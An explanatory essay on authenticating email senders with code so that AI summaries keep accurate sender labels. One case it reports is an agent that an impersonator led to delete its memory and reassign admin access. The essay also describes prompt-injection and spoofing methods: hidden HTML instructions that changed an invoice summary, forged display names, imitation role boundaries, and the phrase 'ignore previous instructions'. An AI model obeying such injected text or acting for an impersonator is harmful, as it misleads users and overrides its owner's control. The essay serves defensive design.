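# Keeping sender authentication attached to AI summaries without relying on the model

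## How a message identifies its sender, and what a summary drops

An AI message summary is a short text that a language model writes from one or more messages so that the reader doesn't have to open them. Mail programs and workplace assistants offer summaries of single emails, long threads and a whole morning's inbox. Sender authentication is a separate process, in which the receiving mail system runs technical checks on where a message came from. These checks normally run when the message arrives, and their results are stored in the message's headers (the labelled lines above the body) or in the mail system's own records. The summary is new text and may not include those results.

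Email lets a sender put almost any name on a message. People have learned, with mixed success, to check the address behind the name, but a summary that begins "Dana asks you to" doesn't show one. Developers can tell the model to be careful about senders, but it is more reliable to authenticate the sender with ordinary program code, which stores the result before the model receives any input and then displays it beside the summary.

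### The names on an email

The line of an email that most readers take for the sender looks like this:

`From: Dana Ortiz <dana.ortiz@northfield.example>`

*Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) sets out the grammar of that line. "Dana Ortiz" is the display name, which is optional free text. The address is in angle brackets and has a local part (`dana.ortiz`) and a domain (`northfield.example`). Only the mail system at that domain can interpret the local part. Inside quotation marks, the display name can hold nearly any printable character, including the @ sign, so it can contain what looks like a complete email address. The format does not require the display name to match the real address that follows.

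Two other headers can name people. "Sender" gives the mailbox that transmitted the message when it isn't the author's. Resnick's example is a secretary who sends a letter for someone else. "Reply-To" gives the address where the author would like replies, which can be entirely different from the From address.

Under the same standard, the From line should not contain a mailbox that does not belong to the author, but the format cannot enforce this rule, so it depends on senders to follow it. Forging the line is common enough to have its own entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The entry, *Social Engineering* (2026), describes how attackers alter the From header and mail programs then display the altered version.

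An email also has an envelope address, which travels outside the message itself. When a mail server hands a message to another server, it starts with a command called MAIL FROM, which gives this address as the place to report delivery failures. The envelope address can differ from the one on the From line, just as the return address on a paper envelope can differ from the signature on the letter inside. Readers seldom see it, though the receiving server may keep a copy in a header called "Return-Path". A mismatch between the two addresses proves little by itself, since almost all mailing lists put their own envelope address on the mail they pass along.

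### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

Kitterman (2014) notes in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* that any machine that sends email can use any domain name in each of these places. Three standards now limit this, and each checks something different.

SPF checks the domain in the envelope address, not the one in the visible From line. The owner of a domain uses the DNS, the public directory of domain names, to publish a list of the machines that may send mail with that domain in the envelope address. The receiving server compares the connecting machine's network address with this list.

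With DKIM, a mail system cryptographically signs some or all of a message on behalf of a domain, and the receiver verifies the signature using that domain's public key, which it fetches from the DNS. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) specifies that the signing domain claims "some responsibility" for the message, and that a valid signature shows the signed content has not changed since signing. The signer need not be the author, and the signing domain need not match any address on the message.

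Neither SPF nor DKIM protects the From address that people read. A fraudster who owns a domain can publish an SPF list for it, sign with its key, pass both checks and still write someone else's address after "From:". DMARC guards against this when the domain in the From address has a published DMARC policy. A message passes DMARC if SPF or DKIM has validated a domain that is "aligned" with the From domain. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment, which nearly all domain owners use, requires only that they belong to the same organisation's domain, as foo.example.com and news.example.com do.

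Such a check produces an authentication result, for example a DMARC pass for a named domain. A DMARC result can be "pass", "fail", "none" (when the From domain has no DMARC policy), or one of two codes for errors during the check.

People often read too much into a DMARC pass. In *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current version of the standard, Herr and Levine (2026) write that a pass indicates only that the domain's owner has authorised the use of the domain for that message. It does not validate the local part, which is the part of the address before the @. If a message passes for northfield.example, the receiver knows that a system with Northfield's authority sent it, but not whether Dana, a colleague or an intruder in Dana's account wrote it. The check also does not cover lookalike domains, false display names, or whether the content is true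 or safe to act on. Herr and Levine explicitly put false display names out of scope, though they describe attacks that use them as increasingly common.

A failed check is just as easy to misread, because some authorised mail fails. Mailing lists are the best-known cause. Herr and Levine therefore describe a failing message as "not necessarily associated" with the domain it names. A domain owner can ask receivers to reject failing messages, quarantine them or take no specific action, but the standard forbids receivers to reject a message solely because the owner asked them to. As a result, some mail that fails the check reaches ordinary inboxes, and some of that mail is legitimate.

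### One stream of text

In an ordinary inbox list, code copies the From line of each message into a sender column. The display name may be false, but the code will not put the sender of one message beside the subject of another.

A model-written summary has no such column. The application assembles a prompt from its own instructions ("summarise these messages for the user"), whichever headers its developers chose to include, and the message bodies. The model receives this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer by predicting one token at a time. The address `accounts@mail-relay.example` is a handful of tokens among several thousand. The model may repeat it in the summary, shorten the whole From line to "Dana", or leave the sender out. If the application passed on only display names and bodies, the model never received the domain. Nothing in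 this process guarantees that header information reaches the summary, so it can be lost without a clever attack. *Your AI Just Got Catphished* (Sadek and Kuznetsov, 2025), a security vendor's post that gives no counts, reports that assistants took false display names at face value.

An attacker can also try to make the model misidentify a sender through prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that makes it follow the text's author instead of its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow that instruction. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate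 has no access to the system and only writes something that the system later reads. Anyone who knows a user's email address can try the same thing by sending a message. A fraudulent message could contain a hidden line telling the model to attribute it to the finance director and omit the sender's address.

The title of David C's piece refers to an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is command and which part is data, whatever the data contains. This works because a database engine treats commands and data differently. A language model makes no such distinction internally. David C writes that there is "only ever 'next token'", and thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated. Training a model to prefer its developer's instructions,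 or marking off untrusted text, makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

David C advises putting more weight on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. Deterministic code is ordinary program logic that gives the same output for the same input and does not use a model. The DMARC check, for example, returns the same result for the same message and DNS answers, however persuasive the message body is. He is writing mainly about actions, such as which tools a model may call, but the same reasoning applies to sender labels. Even if text in an email changes what the model writes, it cannot change a label stored where the model cannot write.

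### Priya's three messages

Suppose Priya works in accounts at a company whose domain is northfield.example. She has three messages waiting about a supplier, Acme, and asks an assistant for a digest.

| Message | Display name | From address | DMARC result | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dana Ortiz | dana.ortiz@northfield.example | pass for northfield.example | Hold the Acme payment until Friday |
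| B | Dana Ortiz (dana.ortiz@northfield.example) | accounts@mail-relay.example | pass for mail-relay.example | Pay Acme's 46,000 euro invoice today, to a new account |
| C | Acme Billing | billing@acme.example | fail for acme.example | Acme's invoice |

Message A is what it appears to be. Dana Ortiz is Northfield's finance director, and she wants the payment held.

Message B is a fraud. Its author typed Dana's name and real address into the display name, which can hold any text, and sent the message from a domain the author controls. A mail program that shows the whole line would display both addresses, but a hurried reader would probably stop at the first one.

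Message C is genuine, but it failed authentication because Acme sent the invoice through a mailing list. The list added a footer, which changed the signed text, so Acme's DKIM signature no longer verified. The list's server used the list's own envelope address, so SPF could validate only the list's domain, which does not align with acme.example. DMARC failed because neither check validated a domain that matched the From address. Herr and Levine report that most list software now avoids this by rewriting the From address, but this list did not. The message still reached Priya because Acme's policy is `p=none`, and MITRE ATT&CK notes that mail that fails the checks still goes to the inbox under that setting.

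The assistant's digest reads:

> Dana asks you to pay Acme today.

Each half of that sentence has some support in the inbox. Someone called Dana Ortiz did write to Priya about Acme, and a message bearing that name does ask for payment today. But the digest omits the domain mail-relay.example, the one visible sign that B did not come from Northfield. It also merges A and B, so two senders appear to be one Dana. It leaves out the real Dana's instruction to wait until Friday, and with it the contradiction between the two requests, which might have prompted Priya to check by phone. The digest also omits the new bank account and all of message C, including the invoice and the unresolved question of where it came from.

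Suppose now that before the model ran, code had written a source record for each message, containing its identifier, checked sender, authentication result and trust level, which is a position on an ordered scale of how far a source is trusted. Code could then use this record to compute a trust marker, meaning whatever the reader is told about the source, and print it beside the digest. The model's sentence would be just as wrong, but Priya would see next to it that the request to pay today came from mail-relay.example.

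In this inbox, the dangerous message passed its check and the genuine invoice failed. Code that turned every pass into a green tick and every failure into a red warning would reassure Priya about the fraud and put her off the real invoice. She can't safely ignore failures like C's either, because a forger who wrote `billing@acme.example` on a fake invoice would get the same result. A broken signature shows that something in the message changed, but not whether it was a footer or an account number. The marker for C should therefore show the domain as unconfirmed, and Priya has to check the invoice some other way. B's pass is useful if the marker gives the domain along with the result, because Priya can then see that the message came from mail-relay.example, and Northfield's finance director does not send mail from there.

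## Why a model credits a message to the wrong sender

A fraudster set up the confusion between the two Danas in Priya's digest, but models also mix up speakers when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

### Errors that need no attacker

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mistakes that models make when summarising conversations into ten kinds. Speaker misattribution credits one person's words to another. In the paper's example, a person tells an AI assistant that a steak recipe sounds yummy, and the faulty summary says the assistant found it yummy. Viewpoint distortion removes the speaker and keeps the claim, so "X said Y" becomes "Y". For example, an email in which someone says that Acme's bank details have changed is summarised as "Acme's bank details have changed". Readers then have no reason to ask who made the claim, because the summary presents it as fact.

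Ramnath and colleagues call viewpoint distortion a subjective error. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake but a problem when, for instance, a client is talking to a bank. It is clearly also a problem for payment requests.

To measure the errors, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct summarise conversations between a person and an AI assistant, with instructions to stay faithful to the text. Two human annotators then marked every summary for every kind of error. Of the 192 summaries in the final set, 20.8% contained a viewpoint distortion. Most of the kinds of error that the researchers class as hallucinations each appeared in roughly 15–30% of summaries. Speaker misattribution affected at most 24%, the share with any hallucination at the level of speakers and turns, a category that also includes turns told in the wrong order. The model left out at least one whole turn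 in 29.7% of summaries, usually from the middle of the conversation.

These conversations had only two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant". An inbox has dozens of senders, some of whom share a first name, and many emails quote earlier ones. That should make attribution harder, although the study didn't test this. But the summariser is an older model, and newer ones may make this error less often. Ramnath and colleagues used newer models only as judges, asking them whether a summary contained a given error. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 70.8% on speaker misattribution, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 72.9%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty summaries that the judge catches and the share of sound ones that it clears, so guessing scores 50%. A second model used to check the first would therefore miss many misattributions, raise many false alarms, or both.

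Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested newer summarisers in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. They had five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. A separate model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers scored the reconstruction against the original speech. How accurately the summaries represented speakers depended partly on when they spoke. The two Claude models represented early speakers more accurately, while two small open-weight models often ignored people in the middle of the debate. The effect was weakest in GPT-5. The scores measure similarity, not how often a current model puts a request under the wrong name.

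Cunningham and colleagues also found a reason such errors could go unnoticed during development. They invented a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo would rather buy pastries. They then scored several summaries of it with two common automatic measures: ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning.

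| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Correct, but paraphrased | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The summary that swaps the two men scores higher than the correct paraphrase on both standard measures. A team that tuned its summariser on those scores would reward the wrong summary. Scoring each speaker separately ranks the correct paraphrase higher, but only by a small margin.

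They also tried adding a line to the prompt telling the model to give all speakers equal attention, but this had no significant effect on the speaking-order bias in any of the five models. The bias shrank in all five when the program had the model summarise each speech separately and then combined the results in stages.

### A display name taken for an identity

Message B in Priya's inbox used a display name containing Dana's real address. In December 2025, Sadek and Kuznetsov tested the same technique for Alice, a company that sells AI security products. They tested it on connectors, the add-ons through which an assistant reads a mailbox, using a message whose display name contained a chief executive's name and a plausible company address but which came from somewhere else. They report the same result every time across "multiple models and connectors", but also mention a few cases in which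 the model noticed the domain, which they got past by including an instruction to ignore the headers. They give no counts or model names, so the test shows that the failure happens but not how often. They attribute it to the model passing over the real domain when the display name is in the expected format. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment that separates this explanation from other causes.

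A better-documented case comes from chat. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents with email accounts and access to files and the chat service Discord. Discord users, like email senders, can change their display names, but each Discord account has a permanent user ID.

One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and had an owner called Chris. In the paper's eighth case study, a researcher other than Chris kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and told the researcher to take such requests to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

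Next the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, including the suspicions it had recorded. This time Ash accepted the name. At the researcher's request, it deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

The model, the account and the false name were the same both times, but the text the model saw was different. In the first channel, it included an earlier message from the same ID under another name. This doesn't show that agents usually fall for impersonation, since it involved a single agent, and several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. But the check worked in one channel and not in the next, so it isn't reliable.

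Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions. The model could then compare a sender's ID against it in every channel, but the comparison would still depend on the model. Ordinary code can test whether two IDs are equal in one line, without the conversation history. Shapira and colleagues note that their fix is specific to Discord and harder to apply where there is no stable identifier. Email's nearest equivalent is the authenticated domain, which is less specific because many senders can share it.

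### Text that changes the summary

The senders in those two tests mostly just lied about their names. A message can also contain text aimed at the model. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney measured how such text affected one email summariser. Gibney, who works for Forcepoint, another security company, built the summariser himself as an Outlook add-in. It sent the open message to a short script, which merged the headers and body into one string and passed it to Claude Haiku 4.5 with only an instruction to summarise the email.

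Gibney prepared two versions of an email about an invoice. They looked identical in Outlook apart from a little extra white space, but one contained hidden instructions to the model. The reader saw 537 characters of that version, while the model received 1,009. He wrote down what would count as success, then ran each version ten times.

| What the summary contained | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
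|---|---|---|
| The false amount, 46,200 euros | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The person named in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the ten altered summaries mentioned the hidden text or mixed true details with false ones, so a reader would have found no contradiction.

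The ten-out-of-ten result is closer to one observation than to a rate, because Gibney set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, to 0. Repeated runs of the same prompt at that setting should come out nearly alike, which makes the result easy to reproduce but uninformative about other emails or settings. Gibney acknowledges that he tested one message on one model and deliberately left out the usual protections. A commercial summariser with some filtering might well have resisted.

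Gibney used hidden instructions to change an invoice's amount and date. He didn't try to change the sender, so his test doesn't show that this would work. But the script put the From line in the same string as the hidden text, so the instructions could just as easily have targeted the sender. Hidden text can also put a forged security alert into a summary. He recommends, among other things, passing the model only the text the recipient can see, keeping headers separate from the body, and checking the output against the original message. Code can do the first two before the model runs.

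### Style against tags

Text in an email can influence a model that was told only to summarise it. Chat software divides a prompt into roles and uses tags to mark where each part begins and ends. There are separate roles for the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and material fetched from outside, such as web pages and emails. This last role is usually called "tool". Developers train models to act on what the user says and to treat tool text as information, so a command in an email is supposed to have no influence.

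In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on the tags to identify roles. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes for each token) and estimates which role the model is representing that token as. For training data, they took passages of web text that belonged to no conversation and wrapped each one in all five kinds of tag in turn. Because the words were identical, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. In ordinary chats, user text sits inside user tags and also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could have learned either cue.

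They then ran the probes on text whose style and tag did not match. When user messages from 200 real conversations were wrapped in tool tags, the probes still gave a probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, that the text came from the user. The probability for "tool", the correct answer, never exceeded 20%. In a smaller case study on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the right tags, 83% with no tags and 85% under user tags, so the tags had almost no influence. A plain statement in the text about who was speaking also shifted the probes' results, which matters for anyone planning to label senders in words.

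Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, and they found that attacks succeeded more often when it was stronger. They made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. Before the agent wrote anything, they measured how strongly its activations represented the command as the user's. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest readings and 70% of the time in the group with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between.

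The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models could behave differently. The probes also rely on the assumption that each role corresponds to a direction in activation space. Still, their readings predicted which attacks would work, which is decent evidence that they measured something real.

The experiment concerned roles, which are marked more clearly than email senders because each role has its own tag. Messages A and B would both reach Priya's assistant as tool text, quite possibly in one block, with only ordinary words to distinguish the real Dana from the false one. If a model gives little weight to tags made to mark roles, there isn't much reason to expect it to keep track of who is named in a From line.

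This failure is a little odd, because the task is easy. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that chat software reserves special tokens for the boundaries between messages, and that text inside a message can never contain the real ones. A model can therefore identify the role of any passage from the role name that follows the last genuine boundary before it. They prove that a transformer (the architecture behind these models) with just two layers could do this.

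However, training doesn't push a model towards that method. In ordinary conversations, the style of a passage, the formatting around it and the genuine boundary all indicate the same role, so a model that relies on any one of them gets the right answer and the same training score. The methods give different answers only when somebody arranges the text so that these cues conflict. This table, adapted from Edelman and colleagues' proof, shows how the answers differ. The first row holds with high probability when the passage gives enough evidence of style, and the other two always hold in the proof's construction.

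| How the model works out the role | Ordinary conversation | Another role's style | Imitation boundaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and meaning of the text | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Anything that looks like a boundary | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Genuine boundaries only | right | right | right | right |

Real models use various mixtures of the first two methods. Misleading style alone rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation boundaries did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading style. When the researchers combined the two in a set of simple office tasks, every model they tested carried out the attacker's task more than 95% of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72.5%. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was among those above 95%, so newer models have this weakness too.

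### Labelling senders in the prompt

As a remedy, the application could tell the model who sent each message by inserting a line before it with the checked domain and the authentication result. The company that makes the model could also train it to respect this information, as companies already do with the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above any text from tools.

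There is a good case for giving the model the sender's real domain. The model can then write a better sentence, such as "Someone using Dana's name at mail-relay.example asks you to pay Acme today". Code can print that domain beside a summary, but it can't easily work it into the prose. Most email also isn't hostile, and models handle roles well in ordinary traffic. When Edelman and colleagues ran their office tasks without an attack, every model made the correct tool call more than 95% of the time. A summariser with labels in its prompt would probably describe senders correctly more often than one without.

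Training can also help. When Edelman and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B who had sent a passage, misleading style and imitation boundaries both fooled it completely. They then trained one copy of the model on examples of misleading style and another on examples of imitation boundaries. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on.

Models trained on one kind of attack did much worse on the other. Training on imitation boundaries brought no improvement against misleading style. Training on misleading style raised accuracy against a few of the imitations, to 36.2%, but didn't help against imitations of Qwen's own boundary format. The researchers also trained a miniature model from scratch, and its behaviour suggests why. After ordinary training, it judged roles by style. Further training on misleading style taught it to use boundaries instead, but not to tell genuine ones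 from imitations, and attacks that had failed before now worked. The training examples contained no imitations, so the model was never penalised for treating them as genuine.

Protection from the attack depended partly on how code formatted the tool output, a detail few developers would think to test. AgentDojo, a public set of tests for attacks on agents, by default escapes special characters in tool output so that they read as plain text. Under that default, the attack didn't succeed against Claude Opus 5. When the researchers switched to a different output format and adapted the attack, it worked 83.6% as often as the same request from a real user.

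Asking the model who sent each passage tends to repeat the original mistake. When Edelman and colleagues tried it, the model answered wrongly in just those places where the injected text had fooled it. Those wrong answers can still reveal injected text if another program knows the true senders and compares, but an attacker who expects the question can include an instruction about how to answer it. With such an instruction, Gemma 4 31B misattributed almost none of the injected passages and Qwen3.5-27B only 25%, so the comparison would have missed the rest.

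The recommended method uses a probe to read from the model's activations which role the model is representing, and code compares that reading with the role recorded by the serving software. On the test cases, this separated clean text from spoofed text almost perfectly. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have, and it can't detect injections that don't impersonate anyone. It also depends on software outside the model having a record of the true role, which for email would mean a record of the verified sender.

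A model may also give labels too much weight. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the ones each model had answered correctly, adding a note that a verified source gave a different, wrong answer. The note overturned 45–88% of the correct answers in seven of the eight models. The researchers also varied the note's wording for the five open-weight models and found that hedged suggestions had the least effect and "verified" had the most.

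The finding comes from trivia, not email, but it bears directly on message B, which passed DMARC for mail-relay.example. A prompt label reading "verified sender: mail-relay.example" would be accurate, but a model that responds to "verified" in this way might treat the request as sound. B's sender also controls the body of the email and can write a line there in the same form as the application's labels, with Dana's address in it. The model would then have to work out which line came from the application, which is the same kind of judgment it makes badly in the role experiments.

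*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of adding genuine identity information, though in a different setting. In its benchmark, TrustFork, one model, the orchestrator, hands out work to four others, the subagents. The orchestrator sees a description of each subagent that may name its model or model family. In every task, one subagent has a harmful goal and the other three serve the user.

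The family labels had a large effect. When they were truthful, orchestrators obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When the researchers reversed them, so that a subagent from the orchestrator's own family appeared as an outsider and vice versa, the figure rose to 74.6%. Mao and colleagues also tested attesting the labels, which means keeping them and adding proof that they were genuine, and hiding them. They ran both variants under three harnesses, the programs that connect an orchestrator to its tools and subagents, and scored the damage left at the end of each task, with higher scores meaning more harm.

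| Harness | Default | Identities attested | Identities hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

Attestation raised harm under all three. Mao and colleagues' explanation is that proof makes the label more credible without making the subagent safer. Neither a genuine identity nor a DMARC pass guarantees a good purpose.

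The result is only suggestive. The comparison used a single orchestrator, Minimax-M3, and the 0.2-point rise under OpenClaw is too small to mean anything by itself. Hiding the labels also raised harm in two of the three harnesses, so part of the increase may come from changing the set-up at all. Under Pi, attestation improved six of the paper's eight measures, left one unchanged and worsened only this one. Choosing a subagent also differs from summarising email, because the orchestrator decides who gets to act, while Priya's assistant only reports what people wrote. Still, TrustFork undermines the assumption that adding accurate identity information to the prompt can only help. Systems that enforce trust levels in code avoid this problem because the model doesn't decide how much a label should count.

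A developer can reasonably put sender labels in the prompt to get better sentences, but relying on the model to pass those labels on to the reader is harder to justify, even if it rarely fails.

### Fifty markers in one digest

Suppose that an application gives the model a trust marker for each message and asks it to copy the marker into the digest. Suppose too that the model gets any one marker right 99% of the time, and that each success or failure is independent of the others. For a digest of 50 messages, the probability that all the markers survive is

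0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

or about 61%. Roughly two digests in five would have at least one marker missing or wrong. Someone who read such a digest every working day would get through a five-day week without a lost marker only about 8% of the time. To make 99% of digests fully correct, the model would have to get each marker right about 99.98% of the time, which allows one failure in 5,000.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification. They probably cluster, because a long thread or a run of similar names could cause errors in several markers at once. At the same average error rate, clustering would leave more digests free of errors and concentrate the errors in the rest. The 99% is also an illustration, not a measured rate, and may be too low for some models.

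Hostile text raises the risk of misattribution more than either of those does. Whoever wrote message B needs the model to misattribute only that message, not a random one of Priya's fifty, and he can keep rewriting it until the model does.

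## Checking the sender and recording the result before the model runs

Rewriting the text of message B, however often, doesn't change the result of the check on where the message came from. Code can use this if it reads the result from the right place, links it to the right address and stores it before the model receives anything.

The summariser's code only has to find and copy the SPF, DKIM and DMARC results, because the mail server that accepted the message has normally run those checks already. The code couldn't repeat the SPF check anyway, because SPF tests the network address of the connecting machine, and that connection closed when the message arrived.

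### Finding the genuine result

Kucherawy (2019), in *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status*, defines the header in which mail servers report their checks. On message A it might look like this:

```
Authentication-Results: mx.northfield.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=northfield.example;
  dkim=pass header.d=northfield.example;
  dmarc=pass header.from=northfield.example
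```

The first item, the authserv-id, identifies the service that ran the checks. Each statement after it gives a method, its result and the part of the message the method examined.

The header is ordinary text and usually has no signature of its own, so anyone can forge it. Whoever wrote message B could have added a line claiming that mx.northfield.example had found a DMARC pass for northfield.example. Kucherawy therefore requires a receiving server to delete any incoming copy that carries its own organisation's identifier, unless the copy came directly from another server it trusts. Deleting every copy at the border is also allowed and is simpler, but it loses results from outside services that the organisation relies on, and it can break a DKIM signature that covers the deleted header.

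The summariser's code should accept the header only when its authserv-id is on a list set up by an administrator. Kucherawy recommends that this list start empty and that nobody enable the feature before confirming that the server removes forgeries. Searching the headers for "dmarc=pass" is not enough, because the search could find a forged line that the server failed to delete. Position is a useful extra test because servers add the genuine header at the top of the message, although a few servers along the way reorder headers. Microsoft 365 commonly leaves the authserv-id out of its header, so code that reads those mailboxes has to rely on position instead.

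Some messages have no such header, and others have one with only the identifier and the word "none", which means the server ran no checks. Code should record both as "no result", not as a failure. It should record errors separately, since a temporary DNS fault may clear on a later attempt. It should ignore any method or result code it doesn't recognise.

The mail interface determines whether code can see the header. The Gmail API returns a message's headers when a program requests the "full" or "metadata" format, but not when it requests "minimal". Microsoft Graph, the equivalent for Outlook and Microsoft 365 mailboxes, returns them in a property called `internetMessageHeaders`, but only when a program requests that property by name. By default, Graph returns the sender's name and address without an authentication result.

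AI connectors add another layer, and they don't have to pass the header on. When Sadek and Kuznetsov tested connectors, the model sometimes noticed the real domain, so at least some connectors evidently supplied the From address, but they may not have supplied the result of the check. A developer can test a connector by sending a message through it and looking for the header in the output. Fetching the headers directly from the mail interface is safer, because a change in the connector then can't remove them.

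### From the address to a person

Next, the code splits the From line into display name and address, using a parser that follows the email grammar. Searching for the first text that looks like an address would return Dana's real address for message B, because the display name contains it. The grammar also allows several authors on one From line, and a malformed message may have two From lines. In either case, the code should record the sender as ambiguous instead of picking one.

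The summariser then compares the domain it parsed with the `header.from` domain in the DMARC statement. DMARC has already tested alignment, so this comparison only confirms that the server and the summariser read the same From line in the same way. Before comparing the domains, the summariser must convert both to lower case and use one encoding for domains in non-Latin scripts.

Code should not work out alignment itself, particularly now that the DMARC standard has changed. *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) reports that the revised standard came out on 20 May 2026 in three documents, one for the core protocol and two for reporting. Herr and Levine's core document is a Proposed Standard and replaces the 2015 version. It also changes how a receiver works out which organisation a domain belongs to. Receivers used to consult the Public Suffix List, a shared list of endings such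 as co.uk under which people register names. They now query the DNS at successive levels of the domain name. A summariser that still used the old list could get a different result from an up-to-date server when checking whether two domains match.

Once the domain is confirmed, code looks up the full address in a directory, such as the company's staff list or its register of suppliers. DMARC does not verify the part before the @, so how reliable a match is depends on who runs the domain. For internal mail, Northfield's server can require each user to log in, and the Authentication-Results header has a field for the account used. For an outside address, Northfield relies on the other organisation to stop its users from impersonating one another. *Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020) points out that some email providers check this poorly, so someone with an ordinary account can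 put another user's address on the From line, and the provider may sign the forgery automatically.

Senders must not be able to add addresses to the directory. Many mail programs save the address of anyone who writes, which would make a fraudster a known contact by his second message.

Code can also look up the display name, but only to produce a warning. It can record a conflict if the display name matches an employee but the address doesn't, or if the display name contains an address different from the real one. Message B has both faults. Dana would trigger the same warning by writing from a private account, so a conflict justifies a closer look but doesn't prove fraud.

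### The source record

Code can now write the source record. For Priya's three messages it contains the following.

| Field | Message A | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A | B | C |
| Display name, as claimed | Dana Ortiz | Dana Ortiz (dana.ortiz@northfield.example) | Acme Billing |
| From address | dana.ortiz@northfield.example | accounts@mail-relay.example | billing@acme.example |
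| Authentication result | DMARC pass for northfield.example | DMARC pass for mail-relay.example | DMARC fail for acme.example |
| Supporting results | SPF and DKIM pass for northfield.example | SPF pass for mail-relay.example | SPF pass for the mailing list's domain; DKIM fail for acme.example |
| Checked sender | Dana Ortiz's account, from the staff directory | mail-relay.example, not in any directory | none; acme.example unconfirmed |
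| Conflicts | none | display name gives Dana's name and address | none |
| Trust level | high | low | low |

The single letters stand in for the mail system's own identifier for each stored message. The Message-ID header is unsuitable because the sender chooses it and can copy one from another email. The record should also hold a hash of the text the model will receive. A hash is a short value computed from the text. It changes if the text changes, so code can later confirm that the record and the text belong together.

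Northfield's scale has three trust levels. "High" means an authenticated address in the staff directory, "medium" means an authenticated address in the register of suppliers and other contacts, and "low" means everything else. Messages B and C are both "low", B because its authenticated address is on neither list, and C because its supplier address wasn't authenticated. The record has to include these reasons because the trust level alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

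The record needs as much detail for failures as for passes. MITRE ATT&CK's *Email Spoofing* (2025) offers two sample queries for finding forged mail in a company's logs. One flags messages that fail at least two of SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and the other flags those whose envelope domain differs from their From domain. Both would flag message C, which failed DKIM and DMARC and carries the list's envelope address. If message B's author also used mail-relay.example for the envelope, neither would flag it, because the queries detect forged domains and the author forged only a name.

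### Mail that arrives through a forwarder

Message C failed because a mailing list altered it. Automatic forwarding causes similar trouble because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's SPF list, and any change to the text breaks the DKIM signature. The Authenticated Received Chain, or ARC, is an experimental protocol meant to preserve the original result. Each participating forwarder records the message's authentication results on arrival, then signs the record. If Acme's mailing list had used ARC, Northfield's server could have read that the invoice passed for acme.example before the list added its footer.

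*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) recommends abandoning ARC. A valid chain identifies the forwarders that signed but doesn't describe what they changed, so the receiver can't tell whether a forwarder added a footer or replaced an account number. The receiver also has to decide whether to trust each forwarder, and attempts to build a reputation system for all of them failed. Early adopters kept lists of forwarders they accepted, which worked between partners but not across the internet.

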